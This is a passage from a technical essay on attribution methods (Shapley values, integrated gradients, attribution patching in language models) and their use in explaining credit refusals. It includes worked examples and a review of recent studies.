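The numbers change because a group counts as a single player in the Shapley formula. For the function x₁x₂x₃, again with every feature going from 0 to 1, each feature gets ⅓ when treated separately, so x₁ and x₂ together get ⅔. If x₁ and x₂ form a group, the group and x₃ each get ½. Interactions between only two features don't cause such changes, because each of the two gets half either way. The shift in credit age therefore shows that the model contains interactions among three or more features. It also means an analyst can't get group contributions by adding up ordinary TreeSHAP values, as Sudjianto and Burakov point out.

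Grouping also saves computation. Putting ten features into five groups cuts the number of evaluations from 1,024 to 32. Sudjianto and Burakov use six groups, which takes 64 evaluations per comparison point, or at most 3,200 for an applicant with 50 comparison points. They put card limit, balance and utilisation in one group because changing one without the others would create a record that no applicant could have.

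Methods that group features don't check whether combinations across groups are plausible, and a group's contribution doesn't identify which of its features to name in a notice. A large contribution from revolving credit could come from a high balance or a low limit. Larger groups make the hybrid inputs more realistic but the explanation less specific. Putting every feature in a single group would eliminate the unrealistic inputs, but it would also attribute the whole difference to that group and so explain nothing.

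Grouping doesn't help integrated gradients, because the contributions of the group's features are still calculated along the same line. If one feature is an exact function of others, the analyst can leave it out of the path and recalculate it at each point. In the example, the halfway point would then have a utilisation of 23%, and the method would attribute the difference to limit and balance.

### Filling in values that fit the rest

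Conditional Shapley values average only over cases that match x on the features already swapped in. They keep all the features separate, and if the estimates are good, the averages include only realistic inputs.

Estimating a separate average for every set of features is difficult, and *Fast approximate estimation of conditional Shapley values when using a linear explainer* (2025) describes it as intractable with many features. An analyst can either sample the missing values from a model of the data or, for each set, train a regression that predicts f from the features in that set.

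Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, ran the regressions faster by using TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on more than 100 million artificial tables. TabPFN takes a new dataset as input and makes predictions without further training. On simulated and real data, it was the most accurate method in most cases and otherwise only slightly worse than the best, with a much shorter running time.

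In Olsen and Christensen's simulation with eight features and known answers, methods that assumed normally distributed data were most accurate because the simulated data were normal. Those methods became notably worse when the data followed a different distribution, and a lender doesn't know the true distribution of its applicants. The tests also covered only datasets with few enough features to include every set of features, so they don't show how well the approach works for models with hundreds of features.

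Random variation in the estimates can also change the reasons an explanation gives. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reports repeated explanations of the same predictions for 79 patients in a diabetes dataset. The leading feature changed between runs less often with conditional Shapley values than with ordinary KernelSHAP, but it still changed in some cases. The two methods ran with different settings, so conditioning may not have caused the improvement. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, the packages shapr and xplainfi don't provide confidence intervals with established guarantees for conditional Shapley importances, so an analyst can't rely on them to report this uncertainty.

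Even with perfect estimates, conditional Shapley values add up to f(x) minus the average prediction, not f(x) minus f(r). An analyst can calculate them for both points and subtract, which restores completeness, but the result can be strange. Suppose a model outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, and both features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.5. The conditional Shapley values are x₁ − x₂/4 for the first feature and x₂/4 for the second. If x = (1, 1) and r = (1, −1), both outputs are 1 and the points differ only in the feature that the model ignores, yet subtraction gives −0.5 to x₁ and +0.5 to x₂.

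Defenders reply that conditional values reflect how much a model depends on the information each feature carries, not on the feature's place in the formula, a view quoted in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025). This makes them the wrong basis for a US refusal notice, which must name factors that the system actually scored.

### Paths that follow the data

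An analyst using integrated gradients can also replace the straight line with a path that stays near real cases, but this generally changes the contributions.

Zaher and colleagues developed manifold integrated gradients, which finds such a path automatically. According to *FRInGe*, the method trains a generative model to learn the shape of the data and then follows the shortest path within that shape. *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2025) says that this keeps explanations within the data distribution, but that depends on how well the generative model has learned that distribution. Gaps in its training data can make the path pass through unrealistic inputs, just as they can cause errors in the model being explained.

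The geodesic method of Salek and Enguehard doesn't need a generative model, but its path is set by the explained model's slopes, so nothing keeps it near real data. The limitations they list include the computation needed to optimise a path for each image and the noise from sampling. Another option is to move from one real case to its nearest neighbour until the chain reaches x. *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* notes that a network like this can have more than one shortest route between two points. Two equally short routes can give different contributions.

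Ward and colleagues suggest choosing the most probable sequence of small changes from r to x. For a credit file, this path could reflect how people's finances develop. They didn't test the idea, and a lender would need data on how files change over time. They also require features with the same value in both points to stay fixed. Otherwise, a feature's value could change along the path and then return, and the feature could receive a contribution even though x and r don't differ in it. But keeping these features fixed may force the path away from the data.

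For credit decisions, swapping groups of related features is the most practical of these remedies, because it needs no model of the data and keeps r as the comparison point. The lender can also look for real comparison cases that resemble x in the features that are hardest to separate. If x and r have the same number of late accounts, no hybrid input can be inconsistent about them. But late accounts then can't appear among the reasons, so this suits a lender only if its policy for choosing references already allows it.

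## The same error inside language models

Researchers who study language models create something like hybrid inputs inside the network. In activation patching, they run the model on one prompt but give one of its internal parts the value it had on another. This test is exact but slow, so they often estimate its result from the model's gradients. The estimate is a local linear prediction, and it can be badly wrong when the two internal values are far apart.

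### Activation patching

A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding and passes the embeddings through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between tokens, and an MLP, a block of neurons that processes each token separately. The output of a component, such as a head or an MLP, is called its activation. At the end, the model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit.

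A common test is indirect object identification (IOI). After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". For the second prompt, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, replace the second "John" with a third name, such as "Sally", which leaves Mary and John about equally likely. The output of interest is Mary's logit minus John's. Activation patching then takes three runs:

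1. Run the model on the first prompt and record the output.
2. Run it on the second prompt and save the activations.
3. Run it on the first prompt again, but replace one component's activation with the saved one and let the later layers recompute. The change in the output is the effect of that component.

Here x and r are the activations on the first and second prompts, and each component is a feature. A patch starts from x and changes one feature. In the running example, f = x₁²x₂, patching either feature alone lowers the output by 1, so the two effects add up to twice the true difference. Exact patching measures the effect of changing each component alone, but it doesn't divide the difference among the components.

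It also needs a separate run for every component. GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, has 144 attention heads and 32,491 connections between components.

### Attribution patching

Neel Nanda proposed a shortcut in 2023. Let M be the output as a function of one component's activation, a its value on the first prompt and a′ its value on the second. Attribution patching estimates the effect of the patch as

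M(a′) − M(a) ≈ ∇M(a) · (a′ − a)

where ∇M(a) contains the slopes of the output at a. One backward pass through the network gives the slopes for all components, so two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate every patch.

The formula is the tangent at x, with the sign reversed because a patch moves from x towards r. Like any tangent, it can be wrong over a long distance, and a and a′ may be far apart. In the running example, it predicts a change of −1 for x₂, which is correct, and −2 for x₁, which is twice the true effect.

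LIME fits a regression to many perturbed inputs, whereas attribution patching takes the slopes directly from the network. Attribution patching has no kernel width to choose and no sampling noise, but it uses no information about how the model behaves away from a. LIME's features are inputs such as words or incomes, while attribution patching's are activations, which are lists of numbers with no obvious meaning, so a user can't easily judge whether an attribution is plausible.

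### The first comparison with exact patching

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared attribution patching's estimates with exact patches in a small model that completes Python documentation. The agreement was weak (R² = 0.27). The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, which they take to mean that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as important as they are.

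The slope of 0.53 doesn't necessarily show that attribution patching overestimates effects more often than it underestimates them. An R² of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of 0.52, so this slope means that the two sets of scores had almost the same spread. Weak agreement alone would flatten the line that much.

Their clearest evidence of overestimation comes from individual connections. For the connection with the largest estimate, they moved the activation gradually from its first value to its second and recorded the output. The output rose quickly at first and then levelled off, so extrapolating from the initial slope overestimated the change. Other connections with unusually large estimates behaved the same way.

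The shortcut fails completely if the output measure is the KL divergence between the patched and unpatched predictions. The divergence is zero when nothing has changed and can't be negative, so its slope is zero at the starting point and every estimate is zero.

Even so, Syed and colleagues found that rankings based on attribution patching recovered known circuits (small parts of the network responsible for a behaviour) better on average than the slower search method they tested against. Finding a circuit only requires ranking the important connections near the top, which is possible even if the estimates are the wrong size.

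### Averaging the slopes between two prompts

Hanna and colleagues apply the idea of integrated gradients to this problem. Their method, EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), blends the embeddings of the two prompts, since there is no word halfway between "John" and "Sally" but there is a point halfway between their embeddings. It calculates the slopes at m blends and multiplies their average by the change in activation:

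(a′ − a) · (1/m) Σ ∇M(blend k)

The method uses m = 5. Because it takes slopes at several points, a flat spot at the first prompt no longer makes the estimate zero, and the method also works with KL divergence.

EAP-IG was tested on six tasks with GPT-2 small. Each test kept the connections in a circuit, gave all the others their activations from the second prompt, and measured how much of the model's original performance remained. Circuits from EAP-IG did at least as well as those from plain attribution patching, although circuits from exact patching sometimes did better than both.

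But EAP-IG doesn't estimate the effect of an isolated patch, because all the activations change together as the prompts blend. If the two features in the running example are activations that move together in a straight line, the three methods give:

| | Change from x₁ | Change from x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching, one at a time | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Attribution patching | −2 | −1 | −3 |
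| Slopes averaged along the joint path | −2/3 | −1/3 | −1 |

Only the values in the last row add up to the difference between the two predictions, so that method is better for dividing up the difference, but it estimates the effect of a single patch poorly. In a real network, even its values may not add up to the difference, because activations don't necessarily change evenly as the embeddings blend.

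The circuit found can depend heavily on the method used. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared EAP-IG with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a different backward signal, on six tasks and five models. The two methods' scores for the same example had an average rank correlation of 0.36. Their circuits of heads and MLPs for the same task shared 23% of their combined components, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. Disabling a task's own EAP-IG circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's. The study doesn't establish which method is closer to exact patching, but it is a reason not to treat a high score as evidence that a component is specific to the task.

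### Correcting for curvature

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, keep the isolated patch as the target and estimate how far the tangent misses it. With δ = a′ − a, Taylor's theorem splits the error of attribution patching into two parts:

error = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H contains the second derivatives of the output at a. The remainder is at most L‖δ‖³/6, where L is an upper bound on how fast H changes between a and a′.

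H depends on everything the network does after the patch. Correcting for a neuron would take less computation using only the curvature of the neuron's own activation function, but Zhang and Wang found almost no correlation (0.04) between that curvature and the curvature of the output. Corrections based on it had errors above 750%. Their method instead differentiates ∇M · δ to get the Hessian-vector product Hδ, which takes one more backward pass and avoids building the whole matrix H.

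The same calculation gives a reliability score, the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the original estimate:

score = |½ δᵀHδ| / |∇M(a) · δ|

For x₁ in the running example, the estimate is −2 and the second-order term is +1, so the score is 0.5. Adding the term to the estimate gives −1, which is the exact effect because the function is quadratic in x₁. For x₂, the score is 0 and no correction is needed.

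On Pythia-410M, a model with 410 million parameters, a score threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. It flagged 40% of all components, but only 36% of those had errors that large. The score was much more accurate when Zhang and Wang left out the quarter of components with the smallest changes in activation or the smallest effects.

For one attention head in GPT-2, attribution patching estimated an effect of 0.174 on the IOI task and ranked the head 27th, but its exact effect was 0.765, the seventh largest. The head's reliability score was 1.32, well above the threshold. The correction improved the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th, but recovered less than half of the missing effect.

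### Many short corrected steps

A single correction can make the estimate worse if the curvature changes a lot along the way. Suppose M = a⁵ and the patch moves a from 1 to 0, so the true change is −1. The slope at 1 is 5 and the second derivative is 20. Attribution patching predicts −5, and the correction adds ½ × 20 = 10, which gives +5.

Zhang and Wang therefore divide the patch into K equal steps and recalculate the slope and curvature at the start of each. The error bound falls to L‖δ‖³/(6K²), so doubling the number of steps cuts the bound to a quarter.

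| Method | Predicted change (true value −1) |
|---|---|
| Attribution patching | −5 |
| 1 corrected step | 5 |
| 2 corrected steps | 0.16 |
| 5 corrected steps | −0.85 |
| 10 corrected steps | −0.96 |

This combines the local and path-based approaches, because each step is a local approximation and the steps together cover the whole path from a to a′. The correction also makes each step resemble integrated gradients, because the slope at the start of a step plus half its expected change over the step is approximately the slope at the middle. Summing the corrected steps is therefore close to applying the midpoint rule.

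The midpoint rule takes less computation, because it needs only one slope per step and no curvature. With five steps, it gives −0.97 in this example. For short steps on a smooth function, its error is about a quarter of the error from the same number of corrected steps. In theory, then, the correction has no advantage over integrated gradients with well-placed points.

### Results on models with up to 9 billion parameters

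Zhang and Wang tested five model families, from GPT-2 to Gemma-2-9B. They used IOI, factual completion and a "greater-than" task, in which the model must complete the year a war ended so that it is later than the year the war began. For the last two tasks, they made the second prompt by replacing one token with a random one. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects. In the table, integrated gradients follows each head's own path, with all other activations fixed.

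| Model and task | Attribution patching | 1 corrected step | 5 corrected steps | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
| GPT-2, greater-than | 44.06 | 33.80 | 23.33 | 32.98 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |
| Pythia-410M, factual | 68.65 | 65.58 | 64.41 | 63.91 |
| Pythia-410M, greater-than | 35.68 | 25.55 | 21.47 | 24.62 |
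| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | 14.80 | 5.69 | 2.94 | 3.16 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, factual | 41.57 | 35.79 | 32.06 | 31.95 |
| Gemma-2-2B, IOI | 16.53 | 9.07 | 6.58 | 6.63 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 |
| Gemma-2-2B, greater-than | 7.41 | 0.62 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, greater-than | 19.51 | 7.75 | 6.51 | – |
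| Gemma-2-9B, factual | 60.82 | 56.97 | 56.93 | – |

One corrected step reduces the error in every row except Pythia-410M on IOI, where the error more than doubles. Five steps bring that error back below the original. The errors in factual completion remain large with every method.

The tangent is least accurate on these components, which matter most. Across all attention heads, attribution patching had a median error of only about 4% to 7%, and one corrected step reduced that error by 72% to 90%.

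Five corrected steps take ten backward passes per head, the same as ten steps of integrated gradients. With the number of backward passes matched, seven of the nine comparisons were statistical ties. The corrected steps did better in the other two, IOI on GPT-2 and on Qwen, by 0.3 and 0.2 percentage points.

Zhang and Wang also claim better accuracy with 3.5 times less computation on the difficult Pythia case, where five corrected steps had an error of 18.03% and integrated gradients with 35 steps had 18.47%. But integrated gradients with only ten steps had an error of 17.26%, lower than both, so the claim depends on comparing the corrected method with the longer, less accurate run.

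That result is odd, because the integral along a head's own path equals the exact effect of the patch, so more steps should bring the error towards zero. They didn't, so coarse steps can't fully explain the remaining errors. Numerical precision or a mismatch between the estimated and measured quantities could also contribute.

### When exact patching is cheaper

A more basic objection to correcting each head separately is that one corrected step requires two backward passes per head, while an exact patch requires one forward pass and has no approximation error. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), a follow-up with the same first author, timed both methods on single layers of Gemma-2-9B, each with 14,336 neurons. Correcting 256 neurons with four or five steps took 131 to 170 seconds per layer, while exactly patching every neuron took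 53 to 125 seconds.

The correction takes little compute only if one Hessian-vector product is used for all the components at once. Zhang and Wang explain its use on large models this way in their appendix. But such a product also includes interactions between components, which patching one component at a time leaves out. In the running example, the shared product would add 2 to the estimate for x₁ and 1 to the estimate for x₂. Both estimates would become 0, although both exact effects are −1 and the original estimate for x₂ was right.

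These interactions can be large. Zhang and colleagues measured the ratio of the interactions to each head's own curvature in Qwen3-8B on the IOI task. The median was 5.8 for a set of 32 heads and 77 for all 1,152.

They instead measure a few effects exactly. Given 256 exact patches per layer, they use 64 on a sample that represents the whole layer and the rest on the neurons with the largest estimates. Errors on one prompt often have the same sign, so the method shifts the estimates for all unmeasured neurons by the sample's median error. On Gemma-2-9B, this cut the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same time to measure only the neurons with the largest estimates.

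Plain attribution patching was already accurate in this setting. Its total error was 1.4% to 1.8% of the total effect, and the new method brought it down to between 0.7% and 1.2%. These percentages aren't comparable with those in the table above, which cover the five most important components.

Corrections learned on some prompts can also fail on others. They reduced the error in the average effects of attention heads by 75% to 79% in factual completion, but increased it by 52% for Qwen2.5-7B on indirect object identification (IOI).

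### A model where the estimates failed

Accuracy on one model doesn't guarantee accuracy on another. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied two models that control robots from camera images and a written instruction. They altered the instruction, for example by replacing a word with a synonym, swapping "left" and "right" or deleting the text. They then patched layers in the part of each model that generates movements.

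For GR00T N1.7, the estimates closely followed exact patching (correlation 0.946). For π0.5, the correlation was 0.089 and not statistically significant (p = 0.49). Together, these figures imply about 60 comparisons, so the two could still be weakly related, but too weakly for the estimates to be useful for measuring effects.

Changes of direction caused the worst errors in π0.5. In several layers, attribution patching predicted an effect close to zero or slightly positive, while the exact effect was strongly negative. Leaving out these changes raised the correlation only to 0.097. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that the response may have a threshold or saturate, but they didn't test whether a curvature correction or a path-based method would have helped.

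Checking only the components with the highest estimates with exact patches wouldn't be enough to catch such failures. It would also miss components that the tangent underestimates, such as the GPT-2 head it ranked 27th. An analyst should therefore also patch some randomly chosen components, and repeat the check for each new model and type of prompt.

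## What a decomposition of the difference can and cannot be used for

Exact patching and averaging slopes along a joint path gave different numbers for the same two components because they measure different things. Different questions can be confused in a similar way when a loan is refused. An applicant who learns that missed payments were the main reason may want to know why they scored worse than people who passed, how their score would respond to a small change in their file, or what they would have to change to be approved. A decomposition of f(x) − f(r) addresses only the first of these questions.

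### One curve, three answers

Suppose a risk score depends on a single feature through f(x) = x(3 − x). The applicant has x = 2, the comparison point is r = 0, and the lender declines anyone who scores above 1.5.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Why is the applicant's score 2 higher than the score at r? | The feature contributes +2. |
| What would a small increase in the feature do? | Lower the score, because the slope at x = 2 is 3 − 2x = −1. |
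| What is the smallest change that would reverse the refusal? | An increase of 0.37. |

With only one feature, completeness means that its contribution must equal the whole difference, so +2 is correct. But the score peaks at x = 1.5 and is falling at the applicant's value. An applicant who took the plus sign as advice to lower the feature would first make the score worse, and would not pass until the feature was down to 0.63.

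The tangent at x is accurate for the small change. For an increase of 0.1, it predicts a score of 1.9, and the true score is 1.89. It also gives the right direction for reversing the refusal, but it overestimates the necessary increase as 0.5 instead of 0.37 because the curve gets steeper.

Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022) make a general case for slopes in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*. They want a feature's score to be proportional to the change in the output when that feature changes. They prove that, for differentiable classifiers, any method with this property is either equivalent to using the slopes or based on a worse approximation of the model.

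How small the change has to be depends on the model. In one of their examples, a classifier assigns higher probabilities to values farther from zero in either direction. At −0.5 the probability is 0.56. Raising the feature to 0 lowers the probability to 0.50, while raising it to 1 increases the probability to 0.73, so no single sign for the feature's effect is right for both changes.

### What contributions reveal about nearby inputs

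*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) presents the most serious case against complete decompositions. Its theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear, like SHAP and integrated gradients, and to models from a moderately rich class, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy. In the worst case, no rule based on the contributions beats random guessing at deciding between two hypotheses about the model near x, for example whether raising a feature raises or lowers the output.

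An example with one feature shows why. The functions x(3 − x) and x both output 0 at r = 0 and 2 at x = 2, so every complete method gives the feature a contribution of +2 in both. Their slopes at x = 2 are −1 and +1, but a reader can't tell from the contribution which function the lender is using.

The same construction works with several features. Suppose we add to any model a term that depends only on feature k, is zero near x and is nonzero at r. Under baseline Shapley or integrated gradients, the contribution of feature k falls by the term's value at r, although the model hasn't changed near x. A feature's contribution can therefore take any value, whatever the model does near x.

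A worst-case theorem doesn't show how often contributions mislead in practice. For x(3 − x), the contribution against r = 0 is positive for all values between 0 and 3, but the slope is negative above 1.5, so the sign of the contribution gives the wrong direction of local change for half of those values.

An analyst who wants to know the effect of a small increase in x can run the model at x = 2.1 and doesn't need contributions.

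The contribution of +2 is still true, because both functions rise by 2 between r and x. The theorem limits what anyone can infer about other inputs from contributions. It does not settle whether contributions properly account for f(x) − f(r). Sarpong and Commey describe the theorem as proof of a different claim, that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable desiderata at once.

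Lenders can also avoid the theorem's assumptions by constraining the model. Nair and colleagues' network is monotonic in six features, so anyone who knows about this constraint knows the direction of those features' effects near x. They still don't know the size of the effects, which can be zero. For example, a sixth missed payment has no effect in the scorecard that stops counting after the third.

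Slopes have a similar limit. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (2025), Günther, Szabados and colleagues call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that the model could be. They use Rademacher complexity, which is roughly how well a set of functions can fit random noise. A model's slopes at x are not informative to someone who knows only that the model is differentiable. SHAP is not informative about decision trees unless the trees are shallow.

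Slopes become informative if the outsider also knows that the model's slopes and curvature are small, or if the developer attests that the explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood. Günther and colleagues consider these explanations meaningless for outsiders who have no such assurance. They also find it hard to imagine that the methods in their current form would be appropriate under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation. This is a strong argument against expecting an applicant to work out how the model behaves from a list of contributions. It is weaker against a lender's own analysis, because the lender can query the model directly.

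### Why no explanation is best everywhere

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight popular methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients, fit a linear function to the model. They differ in which inputs they use for the fit and in how they measure its error.

Their "no free lunch" theorem uses d, the smallest worst-case error that any linear function can achieve over all inputs. However well an explanation fits in one neighbourhood, its error is at least d somewhere in another. The explanation is itself a linear function, so its error must reach d at some input, and the theorem holds for any neighbourhood that includes that input. If the model is linear, d is zero and the same explanation can be right everywhere.

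For f = x(3 − x) with x between 0 and 3, d is 1.125 in absolute error. The tangent at x = 2 is exact at that point but off by 4 at r = 0. The straight line through the points at 0 and 2 gets the difference of 2 right, but its slope is +1, while the slope of f at x = 2 is −1. No line can match both that slope and the difference, so an analyst can't correct either line's error without losing what it gets right.

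Han and colleagues conclude that looking for the best explanation is futile without specifying a neighbourhood. Choosing r partly specifies the neighbourhood, but the analyst still has to decide whether to use the straight line or the hybrid inputs.

The same reasoning helps explain why methods disagree so much. Krishna and colleagues, as cited by Sarpong and Commey, compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Koenen and Wright (2024) argue in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* that methods disagree mainly because they measure different effects, not because some are worse.

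They illustrate this with a neural network trained on 2,000 simulated cases. One feature has an average value of 2 and raises the outcome by 1 per unit. Its slope is close to 1 for every case. Its contribution under integrated gradients averages about 2 if r is a row of zeros, and about 0 if r is the average case. Each number is the correct answer to a different question. Koenen and Wright therefore reject slopes as the standard for judging methods that decompose an output. Potyka and colleagues in effect apply that standard.

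### When an irrelevant feature gets the credit

A separate line of criticism holds that Shapley explanations can rank features in a provably wrong order. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) argue that these explanations will necessarily mislead, but they show only that this happens for some classifiers. NeurIPS rejected *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), and the paper's acknowledgments recommend reading the public reviews.

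The examples themselves are easy to check by hand. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, use a model with two yes-or-no features:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (the explained point) | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

When x₁ is 1, the output is 1 whatever x₂ is. In their terms, x₁ is relevant and x₂ is irrelevant, because x₁ alone guarantees the prediction. But SHAP gives 0 to x₁ and 0.25 to x₂. They attribute this to the quantity SHAP feeds into Shapley's formula, not to the formula itself. That quantity is the average output when some features are fixed at their values in x, and they propose replacing it with one based on a logical definition of explanation.

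Comparing x with one point at a time shows where SHAP's numbers come from:

| Comparison point r | f(x) − f(r) | Contribution of x₁ | Contribution of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

The zero for x₁ is the average of −0.5 and +0.5. Fixing r removes this cancellation but doesn't fully answer the objection, because against (0, 0) the irrelevant feature still gets twice as much as the relevant one.

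Defenders can reply that x₂ is irrelevant only to what keeps the output at 1. The output is −0.5 only when both features are 0, so x₂ must change to get from x to that output. It deserves some of the credit for the difference of 1.5, even though changing it alone does nothing. But the critics are right that a reader would be wrong to take the larger number to mean "this feature determines the prediction".

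Contributions also describe how the model uses each field, which may not match how the field relates to the outcome. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that Shapley values, LIME and integrated gradients all give importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the outcome. Suppose a lender's file records income with a random error, and another field records that error. A good model subtracts the error from the recorded income, so the error field gets a contribution. That contribution describes the model accurately, but people with larger errors are no more likely to default.

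### Reversing a decision

Contributions can be a poor guide to getting approved, even when the applicant is compared with someone who was approved. In the HELOC example from the section on jumps, the leaf-value method attributes 2.26 of the difference in log-odds to the applicant's revolving balance, which is more than the 1.73 or so the applicant needs to reach the approval threshold of 0.50. But paying off the balance alone adds only 1.11, which raises the applicant's score from 0.151 to about 0.35.

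The same comparison also implies raising the average age of the applicant's accounts from 38 to 74 months. As Luzio points out, the applicant would have had to open them three years earlier.

Luzio tested how much such impossible advice matters. He labelled each feature according to whether a person could change it, and in which direction. He then took the changes that several methods recommended, restored the original value wherever a change was impossible, and ran the model again. The table gives the share of declined applicants in the HELOC data whom the model would approve after the recommended changes:

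| Method | All recommended changes | Feasible changes only |
|---|---|---|
| NICE | 97.8% | 37.2% |
| FACE | 92.2% | 34.3% |
| Feature Tweaking | 78.2% | 20.8% |
| COACH, impossible changes removed afterwards | 96.7% | 54.7% |
| COACH, feasibility considered from the start | 96.7% | 64.8% |

NICE and FACE borrow values from real accepted cases, and Feature Tweaking moves features towards the nearest leaf with a favourable prediction. COACH, Luzio's own method, copies the decisive feature values of an accepted applicant. It had a high success rate before the restriction, but copying from an arbitrary accepted applicant worked almost as well, because copying enough of any accepted applicant's values tends to reproduce the approval.

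Success also fell for every method on the two other datasets in this test. On credit card defaults in Taiwan, it fell from nearly 100% to between 9% and 32%. On the Adult income data, it fell from 100% to between 71% and 89%.

Luzio argues that recommendations with many small parts hold up better because some of the parts remain after the restriction. The HELOC results fit this, but the advantage isn't general. On both other datasets, COACH did worst of all when impossible changes were removed afterwards, as they were for its rivals. The labels are also judgements, and Luzio says nobody should deploy even his best version, which averages 57% over the three datasets.

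A lender that wants to give advice should therefore search for feasible changes directly and run the model on the exact combination it plans to recommend.

### Refusal notices and tests on credit models

A US refusal notice is mainly about the comparison. According to *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning*, it is also part of a wider framework that helps people challenge decisions based on inaccurate data. To do that, applicants need to know which entries drove the score so they can check them for mistakes.

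Another purpose is to discourage discrimination. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that this works only if the explanation faithfully represents the reasons for the decision. Otherwise a lender could give an innocuous reason for a refusal that was based on a protected characteristic.

Evidence on how well explanation tools meet these needs is limited. One of the broader tests is *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), by the research organisation FinRegLab with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford. The team applied tools from seven companies and open-source tools such as SHAP to a range of underwriting models. It evaluated whether the tools described the models faithfully and whether different tools produced consistent results for the same question about the same model.

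FinRegLab concludes that tools for managing explainability and fairness hold promise, and that regulatory guidance could encourage more consistent use. The study's design supports only this cautious endorsement. FinRegLab built the models for the study, so the results may not carry over to the models lenders use. Consistency between tools is also weak evidence of accuracy, because two tools that share a questionable comparison group can give the same wrong reasons. FinRegLab's *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) lists JPMorgan Chase, a large lender, among the project's funders.

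A narrower test is whether explanations stay the same when the model is retrained. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) describes training a credit card default model 100 times with different random seeds and ranking the features by SHAP value each time. Kendall's W measures the agreement between the rankings, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect agreement. This tests the ranking for the model as a whole. A notice depends on the reasons for an individual applicant, and many applicants' reasons could change from one training run to the next even if the overall ranking stayed the same.

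Sudjianto and Burakov come closer to testing the reasons themselves, but mostly on simulated applicants. Luzio uses real credit files but doesn't test whether his tables help a compliance officer. A better field test would use a lender's actual model and refusals, vary the references and the training run, and count how many applicants would receive a different notice.

### Checks for a reviewer

A reviewer should first compute f(x) − f(r) from the model's own outputs, on the same scale as the contributions, and check that the contributions add up to it. If an explanation averages over several comparison points, the contributions should add up to the average difference.

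The spread across swap orders shows how much of the answer comes from averaging. In the invented scorecard with the product term, the contributions are:

| Order | Debt ratio | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio changes first | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| Missed payments change first | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Average | 2.2 | 2.7 |

Missed payments rank first on average, but the debt ratio ranks first in one of the two orders. The reviewer should treat this ranking as close and make sure that a notice names both reasons. Checking each order requires no further model queries, because an exact baseline Shapley calculation already includes the necessary outputs.

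The reviewer should then repeat the calculation with other comparison points that the lender's policy would allow. If the approved applicant in the scorecard had a debt ratio of 0.3 and two missed payments instead of 0.2 and none, the debt ratio would contribute 1.95 and missed payments 0.95, so the leading reason would change. The share of applicants whose leading reason changes is a useful measure of how much the policy matters.

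The explanation should state the output scale, the comparison point or group, and the method, including the path or any grouping of features. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method depends on assumptions and that studies should report them. For a credit decision, one sentence can be enough: "These are contributions to the log-odds of default, compared with 50 randomly chosen applicants who just passed, computed by exact baseline Shapley over six groups of features."
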